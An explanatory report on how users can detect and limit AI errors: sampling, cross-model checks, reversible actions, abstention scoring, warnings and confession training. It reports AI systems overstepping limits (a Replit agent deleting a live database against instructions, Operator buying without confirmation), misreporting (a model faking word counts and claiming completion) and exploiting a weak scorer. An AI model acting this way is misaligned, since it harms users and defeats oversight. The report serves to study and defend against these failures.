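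Those models are old, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. The researchers changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all become the same colour. They can't with these numbers, but they can if there are 15 purple ones, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles and badly on the easy versions. Every model did better when the researchers retold the easy versions in a new setting, so the failures came at least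 partly from memory of the originals.

Success on a short task may not carry over to a long one. The o1 model counted words almost perfectly in short paragraphs, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more different words in much longer ones. A user who tries a tool on a two-page document can therefore misjudge how it will handle a long report.

Newer models still fail at easy tasks. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 requests with an obvious practical obstacle, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the obstacle and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and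 Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The six models tested mostly solved different puzzles from one another, so a user who has learned one model's weak points can't assume that another model shares them.

These tests can't show how often users meet such failures. The car-wash researchers, for instance, kept the versions of each request that a strong model got wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over about two years, on more ordinary work, using 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model tried each task five times and also received it in five other wordings. Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years, but reliability improved only slightly. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many remained sensitive to rewording. So a task that worked when a user tested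 it may still go wrong the next time.

Workarounds can also fail in ways users cannot foresee. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. When instructed to reason in a fixed structure, the model correctly said to drive in all 100 attempts. When the same instruction was part of a longer set of standing instructions, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one set and six of 20 with another. The test covered only one question and one model, but a user who had tried the instruction on its own would have had no warning of these failures.

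A list of known failures also goes out of date. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that it is hard to predict what models fail at and why, and warns that one of its own examples may be fixed before anyone reads about it.

### Updates can move the errors

An update can make a system more accurate overall but leave its user with more undetected errors. Suppose a tool gets 85 of every 100 cases right. Its user has learned to recognise the other 15 and does them herself, so she misses no errors. An update then fixes 12 of the 15 but introduces errors in four cases that the old version got right. Accuracy rises from 85% to 93%, but the user still trusts the tool on those four cases, so undetected errors rise from none to four in every 100 cases. She also still does 12 cases by hand that the tool could now handle.

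Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that ordinary training methods did not produce updates compatible with users' earlier experience on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed training the new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old version did not make. This makes updates more compatible, but a developer may have to give up some accuracy.

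Their systems sorted cases into categories, and each did only one job. A language model does thousands, so probably no user can relearn its weak points after each update. Learning where a tool fails is still worthwhile, because some weaknesses are stable and a task's difficulty is a rough guide to whether the tool will fail. For the remaining errors, users need measures that don't depend on predicting where they will occur.

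### Check by a route that does not depend on the AI

Users can protect themselves most dependably by using AI for tasks whose results are easy to check, and by checking those results against something other than the AI's own account. A persuasive explanation is not an independent check, since the same model wrote it. The model's confidence is not one either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chances of success.

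| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | Crashes, and wrong results on the inputs tried | Wrong results on inputs nobody tried |
| Open the cited source | Invented works and misquotations | Relevant sources that the AI left out |
| Recompute the total | Mistakes in arithmetic | A missing row, unless there is an independent total to compare |

The best direct evidence for choosing checkable tasks comes from a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which people judged whether models' outputs were right. The only tasks on which people seldom accepted wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Even when an anagram is hard to solve, anyone can check that the answer is a word and uses the right letters. On the other tasks, people accepted wrong answers even to easy questions. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might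 do better in their own fields. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the answers easy to check.

Checking AI output takes time, and for some of the tasks people most want to hand over, it takes nearly as much time as the AI saves. For example, if an AI summary of a long report saves 40 minutes of writing but takes 35 minutes to check for omissions, the user gains five minutes.

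### Check a random sample

When there is too much output to check in full, a user can check a random sample. The sample has to be random because she would otherwise tend to pick outputs that look odd, and many errors look normal. If a share p of outputs contain an error, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of outputs with an error | Chance of finding one in 30 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
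|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

Checking 30 outputs will usually reveal at least one error if the system is wrong one time in 20. It will almost always miss an error that occurs once in a thousand outputs, even if that error could bankrupt the user. Checking a sample helps a user decide whether a batch of work is fit to use, but it gives little protection against rare, serious errors. Where a single mistake could do great harm, the user should check every output.

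If a system makes errors in 5% of its outputs, a user who checks 30 of them has a 79% chance of catching at least one error, assuming she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only a third of them, the chance falls to 40%. She will do better to check 30 outputs properly against the source than to skim 100.

The case for sampling rests on probability theory, so it applies to any model, provided the sample comes from the outputs being checked. A sample from March is weak evidence about work the AI did in June, after an update. If a sample contains an error, the user should look for its cause before using the remaining outputs, because the same cause may have affected them.

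### Ask a second system, or ask again

Users can also look for errors by asking a second model the same question. If the answers disagree, at least one must be wrong or incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

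Choosing models from different companies protects users from shared errors less than they might expect. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, yet the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so comparing their answers would almost never have revealed an error that both made.

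Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would also lead two people to choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Part may also arise because the official answer to a question is wrong, in which case two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. Neither explanation makes it safer for a user to rely on agreement between models when a wrong answer is tempting.

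A second model fails to expose an error when it gives the same wrong answer as the first. The proportion of the first model's errors hidden this way is how often the second model is also wrong when the first is, multiplied by how often it then gives the same wrong answer. In the table below, the 60% comes from Kim and colleagues and the 87% from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on legal questions. The figures in the second column are assumptions.

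| How closely the errors are related | Second model is also wrong | Both give the same wrong answer | Errors hidden by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 5% error rate and three wrong options | 5% | 33% | 1.7% |
| Partly shared | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Largely shared | 80% | 87% | 70% |

Suppose the first model is wrong in 5% of its answers, and the user checks every answer on which the two models disagree. If their errors are partly shared, this reduces undetected errors from 5% of answers to 1.5%. The check is well worth doing, but it leaves 18 times as many undetected errors as she would expect if she thought the models' errors were independent.

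Asking more models does not solve the problem. In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%). A user who doesn't know which model is best might still gain from a vote, but she can't treat a large majority as proof that an answer is right.

A user can also ask the second model to check the first model's answer instead of answering the question itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used this way overrated systems less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. They also underrated more accurate systems, so users would be told that some correct answers were wrong.

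Asking the same model a question several times can reveal errors that it makes only some of the time. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one otherwise, three attempts have a 72% chance of producing a disagreement. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, repetition won't reveal the error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) suggests that repetition is more useful for long tasks, because when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from random variation rather than consistent mistakes. This was true even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern.

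Asking a second model usually takes a few seconds and costs a small fee. The greater burden is the time the user spends investigating disagreements, some of which will come from the second model's mistakes.

### Limit the damage

Some errors will get past every check, but users can arrange their work so that these errors do less harm. The simplest way is to keep the AI's actions reversible. For example, the AI can write to a copy of a file, save an email as a draft or propose a change that someone applies later.

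Users need safeguards outside the AI because instructions to it are not enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the programming company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and another in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Safeguards could include a backup the AI can't reach, an account that can read records but not delete them, or a spending limit set by the bank.

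A person should approve any action that could cause a large loss before it is taken. Rabanser and colleagues argue that programming assistants have become popular despite their unreliability partly because the programmer can catch a mistake before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may be useful with such review but unacceptable when it works alone. But the physicians in Biro's experiment had the final say on every message and still missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Approval works best when the reviewer has few decisions to approve, enough time for each and the source document at hand.

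Users who connect to a model through a programming interface can often choose a fixed version, so that an update doesn't change the model without their knowledge. What they have learned about its weak points therefore still applies. But they give up improvements, and they will have to switch eventually because companies retire old versions. Before switching, a user can run the new version on past cases with confirmed answers, especially cases the old version got right. This would expose the kind of new errors that Bansal and colleagues describe, as long as the past cases include similar ones.

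Staying on a fixed model version does not protect users against faults in the surrounding software. The bugs described in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem affected the servers, so a customer who had chosen a particular version of Sonnet 4 could still get bad answers from it. The Claude Code faults of 2026 also left the model unchanged.

Users can best protect themselves against faults like these by recording the model, platform and date for each piece of work. The bug that inserted out-of-place characters occurred only on Anthropic's own service, where it affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A customer who had used Opus 4.1 through Amazon could rule it out. The routing error did affect Amazon's customers, starting on 12 August, and Anthropic finished fixing it there on 18 September, two days later than on its own service. Without a record of the platform,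 a customer would not know which days' work to recheck.

The evidence for these precautions comes mainly from incidents and long practice in other kinds of engineering. The studies here did not compare users who took them with users who didn't. But backups and records take little time or money, and they help with any error, including kinds nobody has thought of.

### Report errors with examples

A report can help the developer only if it describes the error precisely enough to investigate. It should include:

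- the exact input and output;
- the date, platform, model version and any unusual settings;
- the correct answer, with a source for it;
- how often the error recurs, such as four times in five attempts.

Anthropic says that reports of specific changes, examples of unexpected behaviour and patterns across different uses all helped it isolate the 2025 bugs. Pressing the feedback button can also give its engineers an example that they couldn't otherwise see under the company's privacy controls, but the conversation may contain private information. A user can avoid sharing it by reproducing the error with invented names and figures, which also shows that the error doesn't depend on one particular document.

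Most users say nothing when a conversation fails. Potts and Sudhof note that without reports, companies rely mainly on general statistics, such as response times and satisfaction scores, and on manual review of individual conversations. One good report can therefore help a great deal, as it did when a user traced the slow programs in Codex to their cause.

Most users who report errors should not expect a prompt investigation. Anthropic did not begin investigating the complaints of August 2025 until late that month. Users also cannot count on being told that an error affected their own work. Anthropic's postmortem lists dates, models and platforms, and estimates how many people the routing error reached, but it does not describe notifying them individually. Customers had to find the public account and compare it with their own records.

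### A worked case: 200 tenancy agreements

An example with invented numbers shows how users can combine these measures. Suppose a letting agency has an AI read 200 tenancy agreements and fill in a table with each tenant's name, address, start date, rent, deposit and notice period. Checking one full record against its agreement takes five minutes, so checking all 200 would take nearly 17 hours. The manager wants to spend about a third of that time.

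She first saves the AI's table separately from the agency's live records and notes the model, platform and date. Then she looks for an independent source to check it against. The agency's bank records show what each tenant pays, so a simple program can compare all 200 rents in the table with them. It finds six differences. Two are rent increases, and the AI misread the other four. No such record exists for notice periods.

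Next she checks 30 random records in full. If ten of the 200 contained errors, she would have an 81% chance of finding at least one, slightly higher than the 79% in the table above because she never draws the same record twice. She finds two wrong notice periods and no other errors.

Both errors she found were in the same field, where she had checked 30 values. That is an error rate of 6.7%, or about 13 errors across the 200 agreements, though with so few errors the true number could be anywhere from 2 to about 44. The rate across all 180 values she checked is only 1.1%, which sounds acceptable because it includes the fields where she found no errors. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's success on some fields of a dataset often failed to carry over to another field, which is a reason to look at each field separately. The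 models there were predicting missing values, which is harder than copying them from documents, but the same caution makes sense here.

Both wrong notice periods come from agreements with a later amendment that the AI ignored. A text search finds 24 amended agreements, four of which were already in her sample. She checks the notice period in the other 20 and finds seven more errors.

She then has a second model extract the notice periods. It disagrees with her corrected table on eight of the agreements without amendments. The first model was wrong on three of these, and the second was wrong on the other five. The second model gave the same wrong answer as the first on six of the nine amended agreements that the first got wrong. If she had relied only on the comparison, those six errors would have looked like confirmed answers.

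Finally, she checks the notice period in 30 more agreements, chosen at random from those she has not yet opened. All 30 are correct, but up to about a tenth of the rest could still be wrong.

| Step | Time (minutes) | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all rents with bank records | 60 | 4 |
| Check 30 random records in full | 150 | 2 |
| Check notice periods in the other 20 amended agreements | 40 | 7 |
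| Check disagreements with a second model | 16 | 3 |
| Check notice periods in 30 more agreements | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 326 | 16 |

She has found 16 errors in about five and a half hours. Some may remain, so she makes a rule that nobody sends a tenant notice without first opening that tenant's agreement. The check takes two minutes and catches a wrong notice period before it does harm. She didn't have time to open all 200 agreements at the start, but the agency may end only 15 tenancies a year.

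She also writes a short, invented agreement with an amendment, confirms that the AI makes the same mistake on it, and sends the agreement to the provider. If the provider later announces a fault that affected the model on certain days, she can tell from her notes whether she needs to recheck the table.

### Who cannot use these measures?

The manager could read a tenancy agreement, had the originals and could spare most of a day. Many users lack the knowledge, the documents or the time. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's symptoms may not be able to judge the answer, and a second chatbot may make the same mistake. An employee who is expected to work twice as fast because she uses AI has no time to check a sample of its output. Someone who reads a summary of a document she isn't allowed to see can't check it against the original. People who use a free app often can't choose a version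 of the model that won't change, or find out which version they used.

People subject to a decision are in an even weaker position, because they never see the output. If the agency's table gives the wrong notice period, a tenant could lose her home too early. She can catch the error if she has kept her copy of the agreement and knows to check it, but she can't audit the table, choose the model or record its version.

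Shared errors can also affect the same person at several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Good recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. But if one model misjudges an applicant, the others are more likely to misjudge her in the same way, and she cannot tell from the rejections alone whether they were mistakes. Only the firms can check a sample of the applications their models rejected.

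## Can AI systems be made to show their own errors?

A parent who can't judge a chatbot's answer about her child's symptoms needs the system to indicate when it may be wrong. It could abstain from answering, attach a warning, or add a report of its faults. Any of these would give her a reason to phone a doctor instead of acting on a false answer. But a system that abstains too readily withholds correct answers, and people learn to ignore warnings that appear too often.

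### Why models guess instead of abstaining

In most tests of language models, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring rewards guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, compared with none if it abstains. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates.

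"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers about facts such as birthdays to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model can learn grammar from patterns that recur throughout the text, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about her. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer these questions, but developers compare versions using tests in which declining never scores better than guessing.

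The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper gives 2, a slip). Answering with 80% confidence then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and answering with 70% confidence loses 0.2.

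Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a cautious model that did well on a dedicated hallucination test would still lose points on the other benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

The rule works as intended only if the grader catches every wrong answer. Language models grade several of these benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues note that they may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. If the grader catches a share d of wrong answers and gives the rest a point, answering pays whenever

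p > 1 − (1 − t)/d.

If t = 0.75 and the grader catches half of the errors, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. If the grader catches a quarter of them, the threshold falls to zero, and guessing is always worthwhile again.

### How often do models answer wrongly?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same team gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table shows percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

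| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Abstained, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

For every 100 questions, the safeguard withheld 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. That is a good tradeoff for anyone who would act on the answers, but GPT-5's score would drop from 49% to 42% on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, and even with no penalty, when the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

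Newer models know more, but they still give wrong answers when they could abstain. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests models on 6,000 questions in fields such as law and health. Its index adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalize abstaining. In the October 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 and gets 68% of the questions right. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, Fable 5.1 answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 10% unanswered or only partly answered.

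Claude 4.1 Opus led the benchmark when it first appeared in 2025, with an index of 4.8. It got 36% of the questions right, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, so it must have got about 31% wrong. Wrong answers have therefore become less common at the top of the table, but apparently because models know more, not because they abstain more. Claude 4.1 Opus gave wrong answers to about half of the questions it failed to get right, while Fable 5.1 does so for about two thirds. The comparison is rough because the questions may have changed since 2025.

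Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the "hallucination rate". Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88% meant that it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right, not that 88% of its answers were false. A low rate doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

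Developers can also train models by rewarding them for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this with problems that have verifiable answers, including mathematics problems. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Too large a reward would encourage the model to decline questions it could have answered.

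### Limits of abstention

A model can abstain only when there is some sign that its answer is doubtful. Comparing two attempts can't expose an error that appears in both, which is probably why the safeguard still left 9 to 20 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Abstention also helps little when the model misunderstands the request. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error leaves out such cases because nothing in the question or the answer shows the mistake. Yet answers to the wrong question were one of the three dominant failure patterns in the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied. A model could avoid some of these failures by asking what the user meant, but right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for that either.

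The right threshold depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's load limit could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state how sure they need the system to be, so outside a test the developer or the model has to estimate the threshold. Some users would prefer a guess to no answer. A programmer whose tests reject most bad code, for example, loses little from a failed attempt and may gain a working program.

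The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a cautious model over a reckless one, but not that developers would build more cautious models if benchmarks changed. That seems likely, though, given how closely developers follow scores.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

A system could answer every question and give a confidence level with each answer. This is useful only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

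Stating a penalty for wrong answers can test this without asking the model for a number. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, so a calibrated model would get fewer than a quarter of its answers wrong. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of both 3 and 9 points, so each would have scored higher by never answering. These scores mean that more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong at the 3-point penalty, and more than a tenth at the 9-point penalty.

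Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score at that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still not often enough. Barkan and colleagues likewise found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so the models may be better calibrated on everyday ones, but users are least able to check obscure facts.

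A model can express doubt by giving a less precise answer instead of a percentage. If it is unsure of an exact date, it can answer "sometime in autumn", which is more likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues list leaving out doubtful details and asking questions as other options, and point out that stating the odds can sound absurd, as in being 1/365 certain of a birthday. However, vaguer answers are harder to grade, and a test that accepts only the exact date will mark "autumn" as wrong.

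### How much does a warning help?

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and attaches a warning to any output it rates as doubtful. The warnings appear on 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The user sees 125 warnings, of which 30 (24%) are right. Twenty errors remain among the 875 unmarked outputs, so about 2.3% of those are wrong. That is less than half the 5% error rate of the same system without warnings, but users still can't safely assume that an unmarked output is correct.

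The warnings do save time. If checking an output takes five minutes and always reveals an error, the user spends about 21 minutes per error on the marked outputs, 100 minutes if she checks outputs at random, and 219 minutes on the unmarked ones. What she should do depends on how much time an undetected error would cost her:

- If it would cost less than 21 minutes, no check is worth the time, even with a warning.
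- Between 21 and 219 minutes, she should check the marked outputs and accept the others.
- Above 219 minutes, she should check everything, and the warnings only tell her where to start.

An error in a medical dose or a court filing is far more serious than the loss of 219 minutes. Warnings are most useful for the large amount of ordinary work that is neither trivial nor this serious.

This assumes the user takes every warning seriously, but three out of four are false alarms. She may also read unmarked outputs less carefully than she would without warnings. The following figures assume she catches a third of errors when reading without help, as Biro's physicians did, and every error in an output she checks because of a warning.

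| How the user behaves | Errors caught | Errors undetected |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 17 | 33 |
| Checks every marked output and reads the rest as before | 37 | 13 |
| Checks every marked output and accepts the rest | 30 | 20 |
| Checks half of the marked outputs and accepts the rest | 15 | 35 |

The same warnings can reduce undetected errors by more than half or make them slightly more common. The risk is greatest for careful readers. Someone who caught 70% of errors without help would miss 15 of the 50, but if she came to rely on the warnings and accepted everything else, she would miss 20. The experiments on automation complacency, and on recruiters who had a better AI, give some reason to expect this kind of reliance.

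A developer can adjust how easily the system issues warnings. The first and third settings below are also invented.

| Setting | Errors marked | Correct outputs marked | Total warnings | Warnings that are right | Errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 15 (30%) | 19 (2%) | 34 | 44% | 35 |
| Medium | 30 (60%) | 95 (10%) | 125 | 24% | 20 |
| Liberal | 45 (90%) | 380 (40%) | 425 | 11% | 5 |

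No setting is best for everyone. A hospital might accept 425 warnings to leave only five errors unmarked, but an office worker would soon stop reading them. Warnings also become less credible as the system improves. If 5 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the medium setting would produce about 103 warnings, and only three of them would be right.

### Training a model to report its own faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to report where its answer fell short. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

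OpenAI trains the answer and the confession with separate rewards. The answer's reward depends on qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness, while a different reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault in the confession never lowers the answer's reward. If it did, training would encourage the model to hide its faults, just as it encourages wrong answers that a grader fails to catch.

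The company tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

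In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak scorer in its main answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions nevertheless became more honest, until nearly all the answers that broke instructions came with an admission. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a coherent false one. If that is right, the method could work even without a good scorer. But this is an assumption, and a more capable model might find it easier to produce a coherent false account.

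Almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. Suppose a model gives a tenant an outdated notice period because the law changed after its training. In an honest confession, the model would list "state the correct notice period" as an instruction and report that its answer had followed it. The user would have a wrong answer and an honest report that it was right, which might be worse than no report.

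Confessions are better suited to shortcuts and skipped instructions than to false beliefs. OpenAI describes its confession method as a proof of concept, trained with relatively little computation and data, and says it reveals bad behaviour without preventing it. The results come from stress tests, so they don't show how often confessions would be right or raise false alarms in ordinary use.

### Agents that report unfinished work as complete

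One of OpenAI's examples shows a false claim of completion. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to guarantee, and it settled for an approximation. But the letter had "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if the model had counted the words. In its confession, the model wrote that the letter did not meet the word-count requirement.

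False claims of completion are particularly harmful when an agent works alone, because the user relies on the final report to decide whether to look any further. Success rates alone don't reveal the problem. Suppose agent A finishes 95 of 100 tasks and reports all 100 as complete, while agent B finishes 90 and reports eight of the other ten as unfinished. Five of A's 100 claims of completion are false, compared with two of B's 92. A user might well prefer B, even though it finishes fewer tasks, because its claims of completion are less than half as likely to be false.

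Ordinary programs can also report false results. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant that Wu studied, a restart script reported success without checking that the service was running again. In another incident, a new daily job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule, which had to be done by hand. Three bugs hid the omission, including one in a scheduling tool that could show a green tick even when the system had rejected a change.

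The remedy for false claims of completion is to check the result before reporting success. A program can count the words in each sentence, send a test request to a restarted service, or read a schedule back to confirm that a new job is in it. If an agent says it has updated 500 customer records, a query can confirm that 500 records changed. These checks work even if the model is dishonest or unaware of its mistakes. However, the query confirms only that the records changed, not that the new values are correct.

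### Software that passes errors on

The software around a model can also hide errors or pass them on. Developers often add a fallback, a second method that takes over when the first one fails. A fallback keeps the service running, but if its output is in the usual format, nobody learns that the first method failed. When one component in Wu's system could not find a file, it switched to a mode that skipped its normal filtering. It recorded the switch in a log that nobody read, and the system ran that way for five days. Anyone reading the output would have seen a label on it, such as "filter unavailable today".

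Wu drew up rules after each incident, and several of them would apply to almost any AI product:

- **Pass on the original cause.** Each layer of software should add to an error message without replacing it, so that "free quota exhausted" doesn't become "Bad Gateway" by the time a person sees it.
- **Keep error messages out of the data.** Sending them to a separate output stream, a change of a few characters, broke the chain behind the invented crisis at Hugging Face.
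- **Report checks that could not run.** One summary counted only the checks that had failed and ignored those that had crashed, so it announced that everything was in order.
- **Read a model's output by label, not by position.** When a model left out one line of a list, the software put every later item in the wrong field, and users received messages with a row of punctuation in the title.
- **Send alerts by a route that doesn't depend on the failing part.** In the nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours setting blocked even the channel meant for emergencies.

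Software can also require a model to label how well supported its claims are. Wu's system now makes the model tag claims that link different fields with labels such as "strong evidence" or "weak association", and gives it other instructions not to make things up. After these changes, the kinds of unsupported claim they targeted fell by 53–92% in the affected job, and tagged claims rose from none to about nine a day. The fall is encouraging, but it comes from one job in one system, and the model chooses the tags itself, so it can still label a mistake "strong evidence".

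Wu also added a daily AI reviewer that looks for faults in the previous day's output. It found real ones, including a fabrication. It also wrongly reported that a text had been cut short, because of a fault in how it sampled the text. An AI reviewer can have the same silent failures as the system it reviews, so Wu recommends testing it by planting faults.

Showing every error also has drawbacks. A service that stops whenever one component fails will be down more often, and users who get an alert for every failed retry will soon ignore all alerts. A reasonable compromise is to recover automatically when the error doesn't affect the result, such as when a second attempt succeeds, and to tell the user when it does. A digest that could reach only three of its five sources can still go out, as long as its first line states that two are missing.
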